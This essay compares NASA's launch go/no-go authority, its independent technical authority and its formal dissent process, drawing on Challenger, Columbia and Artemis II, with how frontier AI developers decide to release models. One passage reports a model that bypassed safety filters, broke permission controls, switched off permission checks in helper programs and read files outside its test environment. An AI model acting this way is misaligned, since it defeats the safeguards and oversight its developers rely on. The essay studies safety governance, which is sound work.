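# NASA's launch go/no-go authority as a model for frontier AI release decisions

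## How NASA decides to launch and how AI developers decide to release

NASA, the US civil space agency, launches astronauts only after a go/no-go decision, the final decision to launch or hold, which comes after each responsible official has stated a position. In the years after it lost the Space Shuttle Columbia in 2003, the agency gave a formal role in that decision to engineers and safety officials who do not report to mission managers. Developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability) face a similar decision when they consider releasing a model that could also help an attacker break into computers or a novice make a biological weapon. They usually run most of the tests themselves. Would NASA's arrangements improve their decisions?

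### From readiness review to liftoff

Artemis II launched from Florida on 1 April 2026 to fly four astronauts around the Moon. Preparing for such a launch takes years. *Flight Certification Approach for NASA's Space Launch System* (Kress, Bordelon and colleagues, 2024) describes that work for the rocket's first, uncrewed flight in 2022. Engineers had to show that the design met its requirements, that the rocket was built to the design, that the planned mission stayed within the design's limits, and that the procedures and people were ready. Officials judge all this against an agreed set of requirements called the technical baseline. Where the rocket fell short of a requirement, the programme needed a waiver, which is formal permission to depart from it, and had to reassess any hazard that the shortfall made worse. Only more senior managers could accept risks above a set level.

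This work feeds the flight readiness review, the meeting at which senior officials judge whether the rocket, spacecraft and ground systems are fit to fly. For Artemis II, it took up 11 March and most of the next day. Wattles reported in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch* that the crew listened in from Houston, in particular to the discussion of the heat shield. The shield on the 2022 flight had come back cracked and pitted, and NASA had chosen to fly a similar one on a changed return path, a remedy some critics thought inadequate. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that the meeting had left quiet time for dissent and that nobody had raised any. He declined to estimate the probability of disaster, though he loosely put the chance of the rocket falling short between 1 in 50 and 1 in 2. Officials therefore approved a crewed flight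 on their judgement of the evidence, without an agreed numerical estimate of the risk.

NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026) reports that the review ended in a "go", conditional on closing the remaining open work. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Review Certification Signing* (2026) records that Associate Administrator Amit Kshatriya and Lori Glaze, acting head of the exploration directorate, both signed the certificate.

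NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2021) shows most clearly who signs and who decides, though it covers a different set of missions, the flights that take NASA crews to the International Space Station on SpaceX and Boeing spacecraft. Two kinds of official sit on its review board. Managers with programmatic authority are responsible for a mission's cost, schedule and success. Officials with technical authority for engineering, safety and health oversee the programmes independently, and are appointed and funded from outside them. The board therefore includes NASA's chief engineer, chief safety officer and chief medical officer, alongside the programme managers, the directors of three NASA centres and a manager from the company that built the spacecraft. At the end of the review, the chair, an associate administrator, polls them all. Each technical authority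 signs a concurrence, a recorded agreement that the remaining risk is acceptable. The chair considers the poll, makes the decision and signs a statement: "I authorize NASA Crew to fly".

A board member who disagrees with a decision may still agree to support it, or may file a formal dissent. Anyone in the programme can use this procedure to have an objection recorded and appeal it, level by level, up to the Administrator, who heads NASA. The chair can still proceed. NASA files any overrule (a higher official's decision to proceed against a recorded objection), along with the signed poll checklist, an audio recording and minutes detailed enough for a later reader to follow the reasoning.

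By launch day the question is narrower. Kshatriya had declared the mission go after the mission management team met two days earlier, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis II Ready to Go on April 1, Weather Permitting* (2026). From then on, the launch team worked largely from limits written in advance, the launch commit criteria, which launch director Charlie Blackwell-Thompson called "your Go, No Go rules" in NASA's podcast interview *Artemis II* (2025). For example, at 5 p.m. on launch day, with the astronauts already aboard, engineers were working on a fault in the link to the system that destroys a rocket if it veers off course, according to the log in NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026). NASA could not launch without assurance that the system would work. The engineers devised a test of the link and had resolved the fault by 5:15.

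About 15 minutes before liftoff, Blackwell-Thompson polled her team, and everyone answered "go". The four astronauts also answered, Scientific American reported. Under the countdown schedule that NASA (2026) published, the team could still hold the clock for up to three minutes at most points in the final six minutes. A halt in roughly the last 30 seconds would have ended the attempt for the day.

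A decision to release an AI model is more like NASA's readiness review than the better-known televised poll. In the review, officials accept the risk that remains after testing, whereas in the poll they mostly check readings against limits they have already agreed on.

### Why NASA changed who has a say

The space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its seven crew members. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and breached the heat protection on the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure from inside. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* gives NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident. The board found that NASA had relied on past success instead of running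 tests to learn why parts were not performing as required. Barriers inside the agency had blocked safety information and stifled professional disagreement, and an informal chain of command had developed outside the rules. Improving the foam would not have fixed these problems, so the board's *Recommendations* included an independent engineering authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost.

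### From training to public release

One example of an AI release is a model from Anthropic, a leading American developer. The model has two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, but a single set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers its path to release. Anthropic first trained the model on web text, other public and private datasets and text from other models, then trained it further to behave as the company wants. To reduce the harm a model can do, developers add safeguards such as refusal training, usage monitoring and security against theft. Anthropic also made a version that lets testers see what the model can do without safeguards.

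Anthropic then ran evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. It ran most of them in-house and gave outside groups access to run others. It judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The model was the strongest Anthropic had released at computer attack and defence. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour as low. It had earlier rated such risk very low, but recent incidents during security tests had left it less sure.

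Anthropic's staff were also using the model, and the company monitored the model's behavior. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic checked, the model had bypassed safety filters, broken permission controls, or started helper programs with permission checks switched off. An outside tester caught the model exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated this a low-severity incident.

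To release a model is to make it available for use, but a developer can do that inside the company, to selected customers or to the public, so the word needs a qualifier each time. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public with filters that block risky requests in biology and computer security. The filters also block some harmless requests, because Anthropic set them cautiously. It released Mythos 5.1, the same model with some of the biology filters relaxed, to vetted people and organisations, with a similar relaxation for security work to follow. Anthropic therefore approved a model together with particular safeguards and particular users, and a change to any of these changes the risk.

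Developers publish two kinds of document that bear on such a decision. A safety framework is a policy on how the developer assesses severe risks and decides whether to proceed. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm must have sufficient safeguards before the company deploys it. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Developers can rewrite their own frameworks, and Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its framework between September 2023 and May 2026. A system card describes a model's evaluations and safeguards and is published with the model. It can be very long. Fortune (2026) counted 319 pages in the card for Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1.

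The safety framework does not always drive the decision. In February 2026 an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, looked capable enough to damage the company's own systems, and for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely. The model passed, and Anthropic released it internally on 24 February. Tests then showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April Anthropic released it only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. This was perhaps the most cautious choice in the sequence, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the safety framework had not required it.

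Anthropic widened access gradually. The group of selected organisations grew from about 50 to roughly 200 by June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model in the same class to be made public. The newer model was itself hardly less dangerous than the earlier one. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic justified the public release by citing new safeguards.

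Both organisations test in stages, accept some remaining risk and keep extensive records, but they record responsibility differently. The Artemis II certificate is signed, and NASA's plan for the space station flights sets out what each signatory attests. Anthropic wrote "we decided" in its overview of the Mythos Preview decision and named no official. Readers can learn what the company concluded about the risk, but that passage doesn't identify who agreed, who objected or who made the final decision.

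### What would have to carry over

Three features of NASA's process might work at an AI developer: separate funding for the people who judge safety, dissent under the objector's own name, and a record of every overruled objection. A developer could copy the outward form of all three within weeks, for example by holding a poll before each public release and printing a dissent form. That would prove little, because each feature would work at a developer only if the reason it works at NASA also holds there.

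Separate funding is meant to protect NASA engineers who object to a launch, because their salaries and budgets don't depend on the manager whose launch they delay. Headquarters can keep paying them whether or not the mission flies on time. An AI developer can move its safety staff out of the product team's budget, but their pay, and often their shares, still depend on a company that earns its money from releases. Whether separate funding protects them depends on who else could pay them, or on whether someone with no stake in the release controls their budget and jobs.

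Under NASA's plan, an objector must log a formal dissent against a specific statement of readiness, so the argument is about whether the evidence supports that statement. A developer would need similarly precise statements to adopt this practice. Recording overruled objections matters because an appeal authority or an accident board can later trace the decision, which gives officials reason to take objections seriously. Decision-makers at a company would face much less of that pressure if no outsider ever read its records.

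These reasons may not hold for AI models, which differ from rockets in several ways. AI dangers often leave no physical trace. Investigators could locate the damage to Columbia's wing, and NASA could examine the cracks in a heat shield, but a model's willingness to deceive its users has no comparable location, and a test that finds no problem may simply be a poor test. Someone who objects to a release may therefore have little evidence to present. Experts also disagree about how serious the dangers are, so a developer may lack the shared technical baseline that dissenters at NASA can appeal to.

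A third difference is that models change after release. NASA certifies a vehicle for one mission, but a developer may retrain a model, loosen its filters or open it to new users while people are already relying on it. OpenAI noted in 2025 that it could sometimes improve models without a major new training run. A concurrence given at release may therefore not apply to the system in use a few months later.

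Finally, developers compete with one another. Fortune reported that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public just over a week after confidentially filing for an initial public offering. A developer can also argue, as a NASA launch manager rarely can, that holding back a model may protect nobody if others already offer one as dangerous. This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what other developers' models already pose. OpenAI's framework includes a version of it. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it first confirms that the risk has changed, says publicly that it is adjusting, judges that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

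## NASA's rules and the reasoning behind them

NASA had set up safety offices after two earlier fatal accidents, but neither attempt produced the independent check that the Columbia board wanted. After a fire killed three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA create separate safety offices, but they got their money from the programmes they oversaw. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission asked for a safety office independent of the programmes. NASA created one at headquarters, but its head had no direct authority over safety work elsewhere in the agency, and the programmes and field centres still funded that work. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called for central funding in 1990, but NASA did not introduce it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recounts this history, which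 explains why the board cared so much about who funds safety work.

### The case for separating safety from schedule

Invented numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose an on-time launch is worth 10 to the manager and 10 to the agency. In an accident, the agency would lose 1,000, of which the manager would bear 200 through a damaged career and reputation. The manager comes out ahead at any accident risk below 5%, because 5% of 200 is 10, while the agency comes out ahead only below 1%. At a 3% risk, the manager can expect to gain 4 (10 minus 6), while the agency can expect to lose 20 (10 minus 30). Even a careful and honest manager would launch, because most of the loss would fall on other people.

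An engineer who gains nothing from an on-time launch, but would carry even a little of the blame for an accident, has the opposite bias and does best by objecting to every flight. At a risk of 0.5%, the agency would expect to gain 5 by launching, but this engineer would still prefer to hold. Real engineers want their rockets to fly, so the bias is probably much weaker in practice. Still, handing the whole decision to independent engineers could replace too many launches with too few. On these numbers, it is better to require both officials to agree and to have someone who answers for the whole result settle their disputes, which is roughly what NASA built.

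All this assumes that the manager knows the risk. If everyone at NASA believes that a 3% risk is really 0.5%, even a manager who bore the entire loss of 1,000 would launch. In her study of the Challenger launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process that forms such beliefs the "normalization of deviance". A part behaves in a way its designers did not allow for, no harm follows, and engineers and managers gradually accept more of this behaviour as normal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same process in NASA's handling of foam strikes. After 22 years of strikes that the shuttle survived, managers had come to see foam as a maintenance issue. During Columbia's last flight, the programme's leaders treated the strike as a maintenance issue long before anyone had analysed it, and saw no need for pictures of the wing.

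Funding engineers separately does little to prevent this kind of mistake, because an independent engineer can come to share it. Separate analysis might help if the people doing it have both the data and the authority to call an event abnormal. The board therefore recommended much more than separate funding.

The board also drew on two theories about dangerous technologies. High reliability theory holds that a well-run organisation can make up for human error and avoid catastrophe. Normal accident theory holds that complex organisations will eventually fail, and that extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity. The board took its picture of a good safety culture from high reliability theory and its caution about adding safeguards from normal accident theory. Neither theory is settled. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*,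 argue that the conclusions of high-reliability researchers have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The board found more concrete support for its proposal in three organisations that already separated safety from schedule.

### The organisations the board took as models

Naval Reactors is a joint office of the US Navy and the Department of Energy, responsible for the reactors on American warships from research and design to disposal. By 2003 the nuclear navy had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The office's director serves at least eight years, which is longer than most schedule crises last. Its leaders ask for minority opinions, and when nobody offers one, management must examine the decision critically itself. Under that practice, managers would have had to do so at the Artemis II review, where Honeycutt left time for dissent and nobody spoke up.

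The Navy began SUBSAFE, its programme for preventing submarines from flooding, two months after the loss of USS Thresher in 1963. SUBSAFE grants few waivers, and a programme manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs approval from both the organisation that owns the requirement and the one that checks compliance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure and observed that NASA waived its own requirements more easily.

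The board's other model, the Aerospace Corporation, is a federally funded research centre that checks rockets for the US Air Force. It follows each launch from the design requirements to the analysis after the flight, and before launch it sends the Air Force a letter stating that it has independently verified that the vehicle is ready. It has no schedule or budget at stake in the launch. The board gave a failure rate of 2.9% for launches the corporation verified, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches, and credited the verification with significantly reducing engineering errors.

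These comparisons are suggestive, but they are weak evidence. The board chose organisations with good records and then looked for what they had in common, so it could not tell how many others had the same structure and failed anyway. Air Force and commercial launches also differ in their rockets, payloads and budgets. And the Navy had thousands of reactor-years of routine operation to learn from, while the whole shuttle fleet had spent about three years in orbit. The examples do show that an organisation can give engineers this much power and still get its work done.

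### A simulation of the new authority

NASA set up its Independent Technical Authority in response to the board, and asked a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to help assess the risks of the plan. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) treated the authority as one part of a larger system that changes over time. They began by listing about 250 ways the new arrangement could go wrong, under four headings: the authority might approve something unsafe, block something safe, take too long, or decide well but have no effect on the spacecraft. They worried about blocking safe flights partly because the authority would then lose its support within NASA.

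They then built a computer model with nine parts that affect one another, including technical risk, schedule pressure and launch rate, the money and skill available for safety work, the ageing of the shuttles, the way NASA learned from incidents, and the authority itself. In the model, a run of successful launches raises expectations, which increases schedule pressure, which draws money away from safety. They based these relationships on NASA's plan, accident reports, books, interviews with current and former staff, and Leveson's long acquaintance with the agency.

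The main experiment consisted of 200 runs, each simulating about 1,000 months of the programme. In each run the computer varied the settings that described the authority, such as its resources, by up to 30% above or below a baseline. In more than three-quarters of the runs the authority worked. Its effectiveness and credibility rose quickly to a maximum and then declined, because success made safety look like a solved problem and managers moved resources to more urgent work. But the decline levelled off, and risk stayed low for a long time. In one such run, a serious incident came only around month 850, when the shuttles had aged badly.

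In the remaining runs, the authority's influence grew just as promisingly at first, then collapsed because it had too little money, staff or support to sustain the effect of its early successes. As its influence fell, problems accumulated faster than its staff could investigate them. The staff first worked faster, then cut corners, which led to poorer repairs and more problems. After accidents followed, managers finally put substantial resources into safety, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to make use of them. Its overwhelmed staff, whose job was to stop unsafe launches, began granting large numbers of waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying.

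In Dulac and colleagues' model, the growing number of waivers, the obvious warning sign, became noticeable only when risk was already rising fast. The number of problems under investigation gave earlier warning. They thought the best early sign might be whether the authority could still recruit the agency's most respected engineers, because staff know which jobs carry prestige.

They also found a gap in NASA's design. The senior officials who held the new authority had their own budgets and chain of command, but the engineers who supplied much of their information did not. Those engineers had to divide their time between the authority and the projects it was judging, so an independent official could be relying on analysis that was not independent. An AI developer would have the same weakness if its independent reviewers relied on test results from the team that wants to release the model.

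The success rate of three-quarters is not a forecast, because a range wider than 30% or a less generous baseline would have changed it. The group checked that each part of the model behaved sensibly by itself, which is a much weaker test than predicting what happens to real organisations. The NASA programme under study paid for part of the work, although the results do not favour it. The simulation is more useful for showing how an independent authority can decay through overwork, complacency and the loss of its best people, even while it keeps its formal powers and separate budget line.

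### What the board asked for and what NASA adopted

Recommendation 7.5-1 of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed eight functions as the minimum for an independent engineering authority. NASA's *Governance and Strategic Management Handbook* (NPD 1000.0C) describes the agency's present arrangements. NASA (2020) issued it as a policy directive and amended it in December 2023, and its printed expiry date is January 2025. The table compares the board's list with the handbook.

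| Function in recommendation 7.5-1 | Closest provision in NASA's handbook |
|---|---|
| Develop and maintain technical standards | The chief engineer and the chief medical officer are responsible for agency-wide standards in their fields |
| Be the only body that can grant waivers from technical standards | Technical authorities rule on waivers from their own technical baseline, and higher management can overrule them |
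| Analyse trends and risks at every level of the system | Technical authorities give an independent view of a programme's technical risk |
| Own the systems for analysing failures and reporting hazards | None among the technical authority's basic tasks |
| Analyse how hazards combine across the whole vehicle | None among the basic tasks |
| Decide what is and is not an anomaly | None among the basic tasks |
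| Independently verify launch readiness | Technical authorities must concur in safety risks, independent teams review programmes at milestones, and the mission directorate approves launch readiness |
| Approve the terms for recertifying the shuttle | None, since the shuttle no longer flies |

NASA's more detailed procedures may assign some of the missing work to technical authorities, but the handbook still departs from what the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted. The board wanted engineers outside the programme to own the hazard analysis, so that managers would have to come to them. Under the handbook, the programme does the work and the technical authority oversees it, while programme managers remain "ultimately responsible" for the safe conduct of their missions. The board had praised Naval Reactors for the opposite arrangement, in which the technical authority is itself responsible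 for safety instead of leaving it to an office that only provides oversight.

There is a case for NASA's choice. A manager who is still responsible for safety cannot leave it entirely to others, and an authority that did all the hazard analysis itself would need many engineers. NASA also went further than recommendation 7.5-1 in one respect, by creating technical authorities for safety and health as well as engineering and applying the system to the whole agency.

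Letting the programme define what counts as an anomaly is harder to defend, because normalization distorted that judgement in the past, and the issue persists. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress set up after the Apollo 1 fire, wrote in its 2025 annual report that NASA's failure to declare a mishap during the 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner was a "diffusion of safety accountability", according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. The panel asked for a rule that would unambiguously require such a declaration.

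### Who must agree before NASA accepts a risk

All technical authority at NASA starts with the Administrator. Under the handbook, authority over engineering and safety passes to the associate administrator, then to the chief engineer and the chief of safety, then to the directors of the field centres, and finally to named individuals at each centre. Authority over health passes directly from the Administrator to the chief medical officer. The programmes neither appoint nor fund the technical authorities, but independence is perhaps weakest at the centres, because their directors hold technical authority and are also accountable for carrying out the projects headquarters assigns them. The directors do not normally make decisions about a project's cost or schedule, however.

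When a decision involves accepting a safety risk, NASA requires agreement from people in different positions:

- The technical authorities for the fields concerned must give their concurrence, based on the technical merits of the case. Because concurrence covers the risk itself, they cannot sign merely to confirm that somebody did the analysis properly.
- The people who will actually run the risk must formally agree to it when human safety is at stake. An official spokesperson may speak for them, together with their chain of supervisors. For a crewed launch this means the astronauts. No equivalent exists for an AI release, where most of the people at risk have never heard of the decision.
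- The responsible programme, project or operations manager must formally accept the risk.

The manager's signed acceptance matters even though the manager usually wants to launch, because it makes the blame harder to spread later and so increases the manager's own share of a possible loss. If that share rose from 200 to 500 in the example above, the manager would stop launching at a risk of 2%, much closer to the agency's 1%. Concurrence instead adds a person who does not weigh the schedule.

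But the same handbook also encourages flexibility. Under the heading "Risk Leadership", NASA describes a cultural shift meant to increase "decision velocity" and tells teams to cut their requirements to the minimum needed for safety and success. The technical authorities must concur in those cuts. For each request, the organisation that set the requirement has to approve the change, management one level up can reverse the decision, and the programme has to keep a record. This flexibility is sensible for an agency that builds everything from cheap experiments to crewed spacecraft, but it makes the technical baseline partly a product of negotiation. The handbook quotes the safety panel's warning that developers may end up with inconsistent ideas of what is safe enough.

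### Formal dissent and the limits of the veto

The handbook defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that an employee judges to be against NASA's interest and important enough for higher management to review. The procedure, which NASA called "dissenting opinion" until 2020, runs as follows:

1. The dissenter specifically asks for the objection to go on record and through the formal process. Grumbling in a meeting does not count.
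2. The dissenter and the other side write down together which facts they agree on, and then their positions, reasons and recommendations. The dissent needs a clear and sound rationale. "Vague or unyielding opposition" is not enough.
3. The two sides present the case jointly to the next level of the authorities involved.
4. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome, or with the way managers handled the case, can appeal to the next level up, and so on as far as the Administrator.
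5. A centre director can ask for a faster hearing at any level, including the Administrator's, if a quick answer would serve the agency and the dissenter.

Writing down the agreed facts together is probably the most useful of these steps. It stops a manager from weakening an objection when summarising it for superiors, and it often narrows the dispute to one or two points that a higher official can judge. But it favours people who have data. An engineer with a strong suspicion and no measurements may struggle to meet the standard of a sound rationale. The engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing were in a similar position.

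An official who overrules a lower-level authority, or who rejects a dissent while an appeal is still open, must explain the decision to the person who raised the issue and to those above that person in the chain. The handbook does not require NASA to explain the decision to anyone else, including Congress and the public.

Whether these rules give an objector a veto depends on who is objecting and at what level. A technical authority has a veto over the programme, because the programme manager cannot accept the risk without the authority's concurrence. An ordinary employee's formal dissent only obliges higher management to look at the question. The dissent procedure does not require work to stop in the meantime, and it sets no deadline for an answer beyond requiring timely review.

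The Administrator, who gives the technical authorities their power and also heads the programmes, can overrule a refusal from either side, as happened before the shuttle flight STS-121 in 2006. In 2002, a task force on contracting out shuttle work proposed a stronger check, which NASA did not adopt. An independent safety body would have held one of "three keys" needed to certify a flight, and could therefore have stopped any launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the scheme imperfect but agreed that an independent safety body should be able to shut down preparations for a flight.

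NASA's approach is best understood as a power to force a decision upwards. A developer that copied it faithfully would let its head of safety require the chief executive to decide in person and give reasons on a written record. The chief executive could still go ahead after hearing the objection. This power is weaker than a veto, but it could still change behaviour, because many bad decisions depend on senior people never having to make them explicitly.

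### Independence needs more than a separate budget

NASA says the safety panel's February 2026 report named technical authority as one of the agency's biggest challenges, along with staffing, contracts and budgets. *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) lists the panel's four principles for technical authority: assured independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, adequate resources, and sustained commitment from leaders. Separate funding secures part of the independence but doesn't guarantee the other three principles. A technical authority can have its own small budget and still have too few people to check anything.

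The authority collapsed this way in the simulation, and the panel's findings suggest that the danger is real. SpaceQ reports that the panel expected NASA's workforce to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960, after budget cuts, early retirements and a hiring freeze. The panel was also concerned about contracts in which NASA buys flights as a service on a spacecraft that the company is still developing. It thought these contracts had confused the roles of NASA and the companies and weakened the agency's technical oversight.

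Dulac and colleagues had tested a related scenario in an earlier version of their model. In that version, more contracting made little difference to risk until NASA could no longer integrate and oversee the work. Past that tipping point, risk rose steeply. If real organisations behave this way, an agency could cut its technical staff for years without visible harm and take the absence of accidents as proof that the cuts were safe. NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, has accepted part of the diagnosis and responded to the panel's report with plans to rebuild technical skills in-house, partly by turning contractors into government employees.

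### The realignment of May 2026

On 22 May 2026 Isaacman reorganised the agency. NASA (2026) announced that the associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, would also serve as chief engineer. The mission directorates, which run the programmes, would report directly to the Administrator instead of to Kshatriya, but the directors of the field centres would still report to Kshatriya. NASA said the reorganisation as a whole was meant to deliver missions faster, but that the chief engineer change would protect "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions".

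NASA's chief engineer is now also its associate administrator, which can be read as the loss of a safeguard. Under the handbook's chain of delegation, an engineering objection would have gone from a centre's engineers to the centre director, then to the chief engineer, the associate administrator and finally the Administrator. Now an engineer who fails to persuade the chief engineer can appeal only to the Administrator, who answers to the President for the agency's goals, including an accelerated Moon programme.

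The realignment can also look like a gain in independence. Under the older structure, the associate administrator supervised both the mission directorates and the technical authorities, so the chief engineer's power came from an official who was also responsible for getting missions flown. Now the programmes report directly to the Administrator, and the chief engineer is the agency's most senior civil servant, who no longer manages those programmes. The person giving engineering concurrence should therefore gain less from an on-time launch than the old associate administrator did, and has far more rank than the old chief engineer. Much of this resembles the independence that the Columbia board recommended.

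Both readings are partly right, and the balance between them depends on details of Kshatriya's job. Under the handbook, the associate administrator chairs the council that measures NASA's projects against their performance plans, including cost and schedule. If he still chairs it, he has kept a good deal of programmatic authority, regardless of the reporting lines. Launch decisions matter even more. In the spring, before he became chief engineer, Kshatriya signed the flight readiness certificate for Artemis II and declared the mission go. If he did the same for the next crewed flight, he would be giving the engineering concurrence and also making the decision it is supposed to check.

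The chief of safety may have lost more than the engineers. Under the handbook, safety authority also passes through the associate administrator. If the chief engineer accepted a risk and the chief of safety did not, the safety chief's first appeal would go to the associate administrator, who had already accepted the risk as chief engineer. Only the chief medical officer avoids this problem, because that officer's authority comes directly from the Administrator. NASA's announcement does not address this case, though the agency could easily do so by sending safety appeals straight to the Administrator.

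On the day of the announcement, Scott Pace, a former senior NASA official who directs the Space Policy Institute at George Washington University, told SpacePolicyOnline that the reorganisation as a whole "looks reasonable" (*NASA Announces Major Reorganization*, 2026). He expected more details to follow. In October NASA (2026) named the Artemis II astronaut Christina Koch as acting deputy chief engineer from 1 November, after a retirement. Her appointment gives Kshatriya help with a very large job, but it does not restore the missing level of appeal, because a deputy is poorly placed to overrule the official she works for.

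The realignment probably strengthens engineers in disputes with the programmes and weakens the checks on the chief engineer's judgement. The weaker checks matter more when the danger is a shared mistake, as it was with the foam. A chief engineer with high rank and no schedule to meet can still come to regard a recurring fault as normal, and fewer people can now point this out to him before the question reaches the Administrator.

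## What happened when NASA officials objected

Before both shuttle accidents, engineers had worried about the part that later failed, but they never got a proper hearing from the officials who could have acted. NASA's handling of objections since then can be seen in disputes over a 2006 shuttle launch, the 2024 flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, and the Artemis II heat shield, the last of which ended with a landing in April 2026.

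### Challenger, 1986

On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA managers at two field centres held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the shuttle's booster rockets. Forecasters expected a freezing night before Challenger's launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers, especially Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters' joints and let hot gas through. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight.

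Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, attacked the reasoning, and his colleague George Hardy said it appalled him. But Hardy also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, which briefly gave Thiokol something close to a veto. Its managers asked for a break and talked in private for about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson repeated their case until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then agreed to support the launch without polling the engineers.

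NASA asked for the new position in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign, so Joseph Kilminster signed in Utah. In his one-page statement, Kilminster conceded that the seals would be colder and harder than before and would take longer to seat, but he called the temperature data inconclusive and recommended launch. He presented this as an engineering assessment and did not mention the engineers who disagreed.

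The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy considered the question settled at his level, so the officials who made the final decision launched without knowing that anyone had objected. Nobody had thought to invite a safety official to the call. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven.

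Thiokol's engineers had data, and the company had the power to stop the launch. But Thiokol depended on NASA, the customer that wanted to fly, and once the company changed its position, there was no objection left to pass on to senior officials. Requiring a signature does little good when the signer's livelihood depends on the person asking for it. Outside testers paid by an AI developer may be in a similar position.

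### Columbia, 2003

The day after Columbia's launch, NASA analysts saw film of foam striking the left wing, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Engineers made three requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which would have required the military's help. Bob Page, who led the group studying the launch film, asked shuttle manager Wayne Hale. A manager at the contractor that operated the shuttle called another NASA manager. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the strike, emailed his own engineering management to ask whether NASA could beg for outside help.

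Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, learned on 22 January that colleagues had approached the Defense Department. She asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures, found no one who did, and ended the effort to get them. Her inquiries did not reach Rocha's team, which wanted the pictures most. Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

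Nobody put a formal objection to Ham, so she never overruled one and left no reasoned decision that an engineer could have appealed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also noted that NASA would normally have required proof that the shuttle was safe, but here the engineers had to prove it was in danger, and they needed the pictures to do that. The pictures might have mattered, because a study NASA did at the board's request found that if it had known about the damage early in the flight, a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible.

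Today's formal dissent procedure lets someone in Rocha's position take an objection above his own managers. He would still have to choose to use it, and in 2003 Rocha held back even from sending an email.

### The no-go positions on STS-121

By June 2006 NASA was preparing STS-121, the second shuttle flight after Columbia, and foam was still the main worry. The external tank had 37 foam ramps, which stopped ice from forming on the metal brackets that held pipes and cables to its side. NASA had removed a larger foam wind deflector after it shed a piece of about a pound (450 grams) on the previous flight. Engineers then found that cracks could form under the thick foam of the smaller ramps. A new ramp design failed in a wind tunnel, and managers decided to fly with the old one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, many managers did not want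 to make two major changes to the tank without a test flight in between.

The ramps had shed only small pieces so far. The largest weighed 0.09 pounds according to *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) and 0.121 pounds according to the Los Angeles Times. The piece that destroyed Columbia weighed 1.67 pounds. But computer models indicated that the ramps could shed pieces of up to 0.2 pounds, and one that size could fatally damage the shuttle if it came off at the worst time and place.

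NASA's engineers rated the hazard "probable/catastrophic", which Harwood explains as meaning they expected catastrophic damage at some point over about 100 flights. If "probable" means slightly better than even odds, the risk was about 0.7% on any one flight and about 11% over the 17 or so flights NASA still planned. Two officials could therefore accept the same estimate and still disagree about flying, if one was considering a single launch and the other the rest of the programme. NASA had never before launched a shuttle with a system it formally classed as an unacceptable risk.

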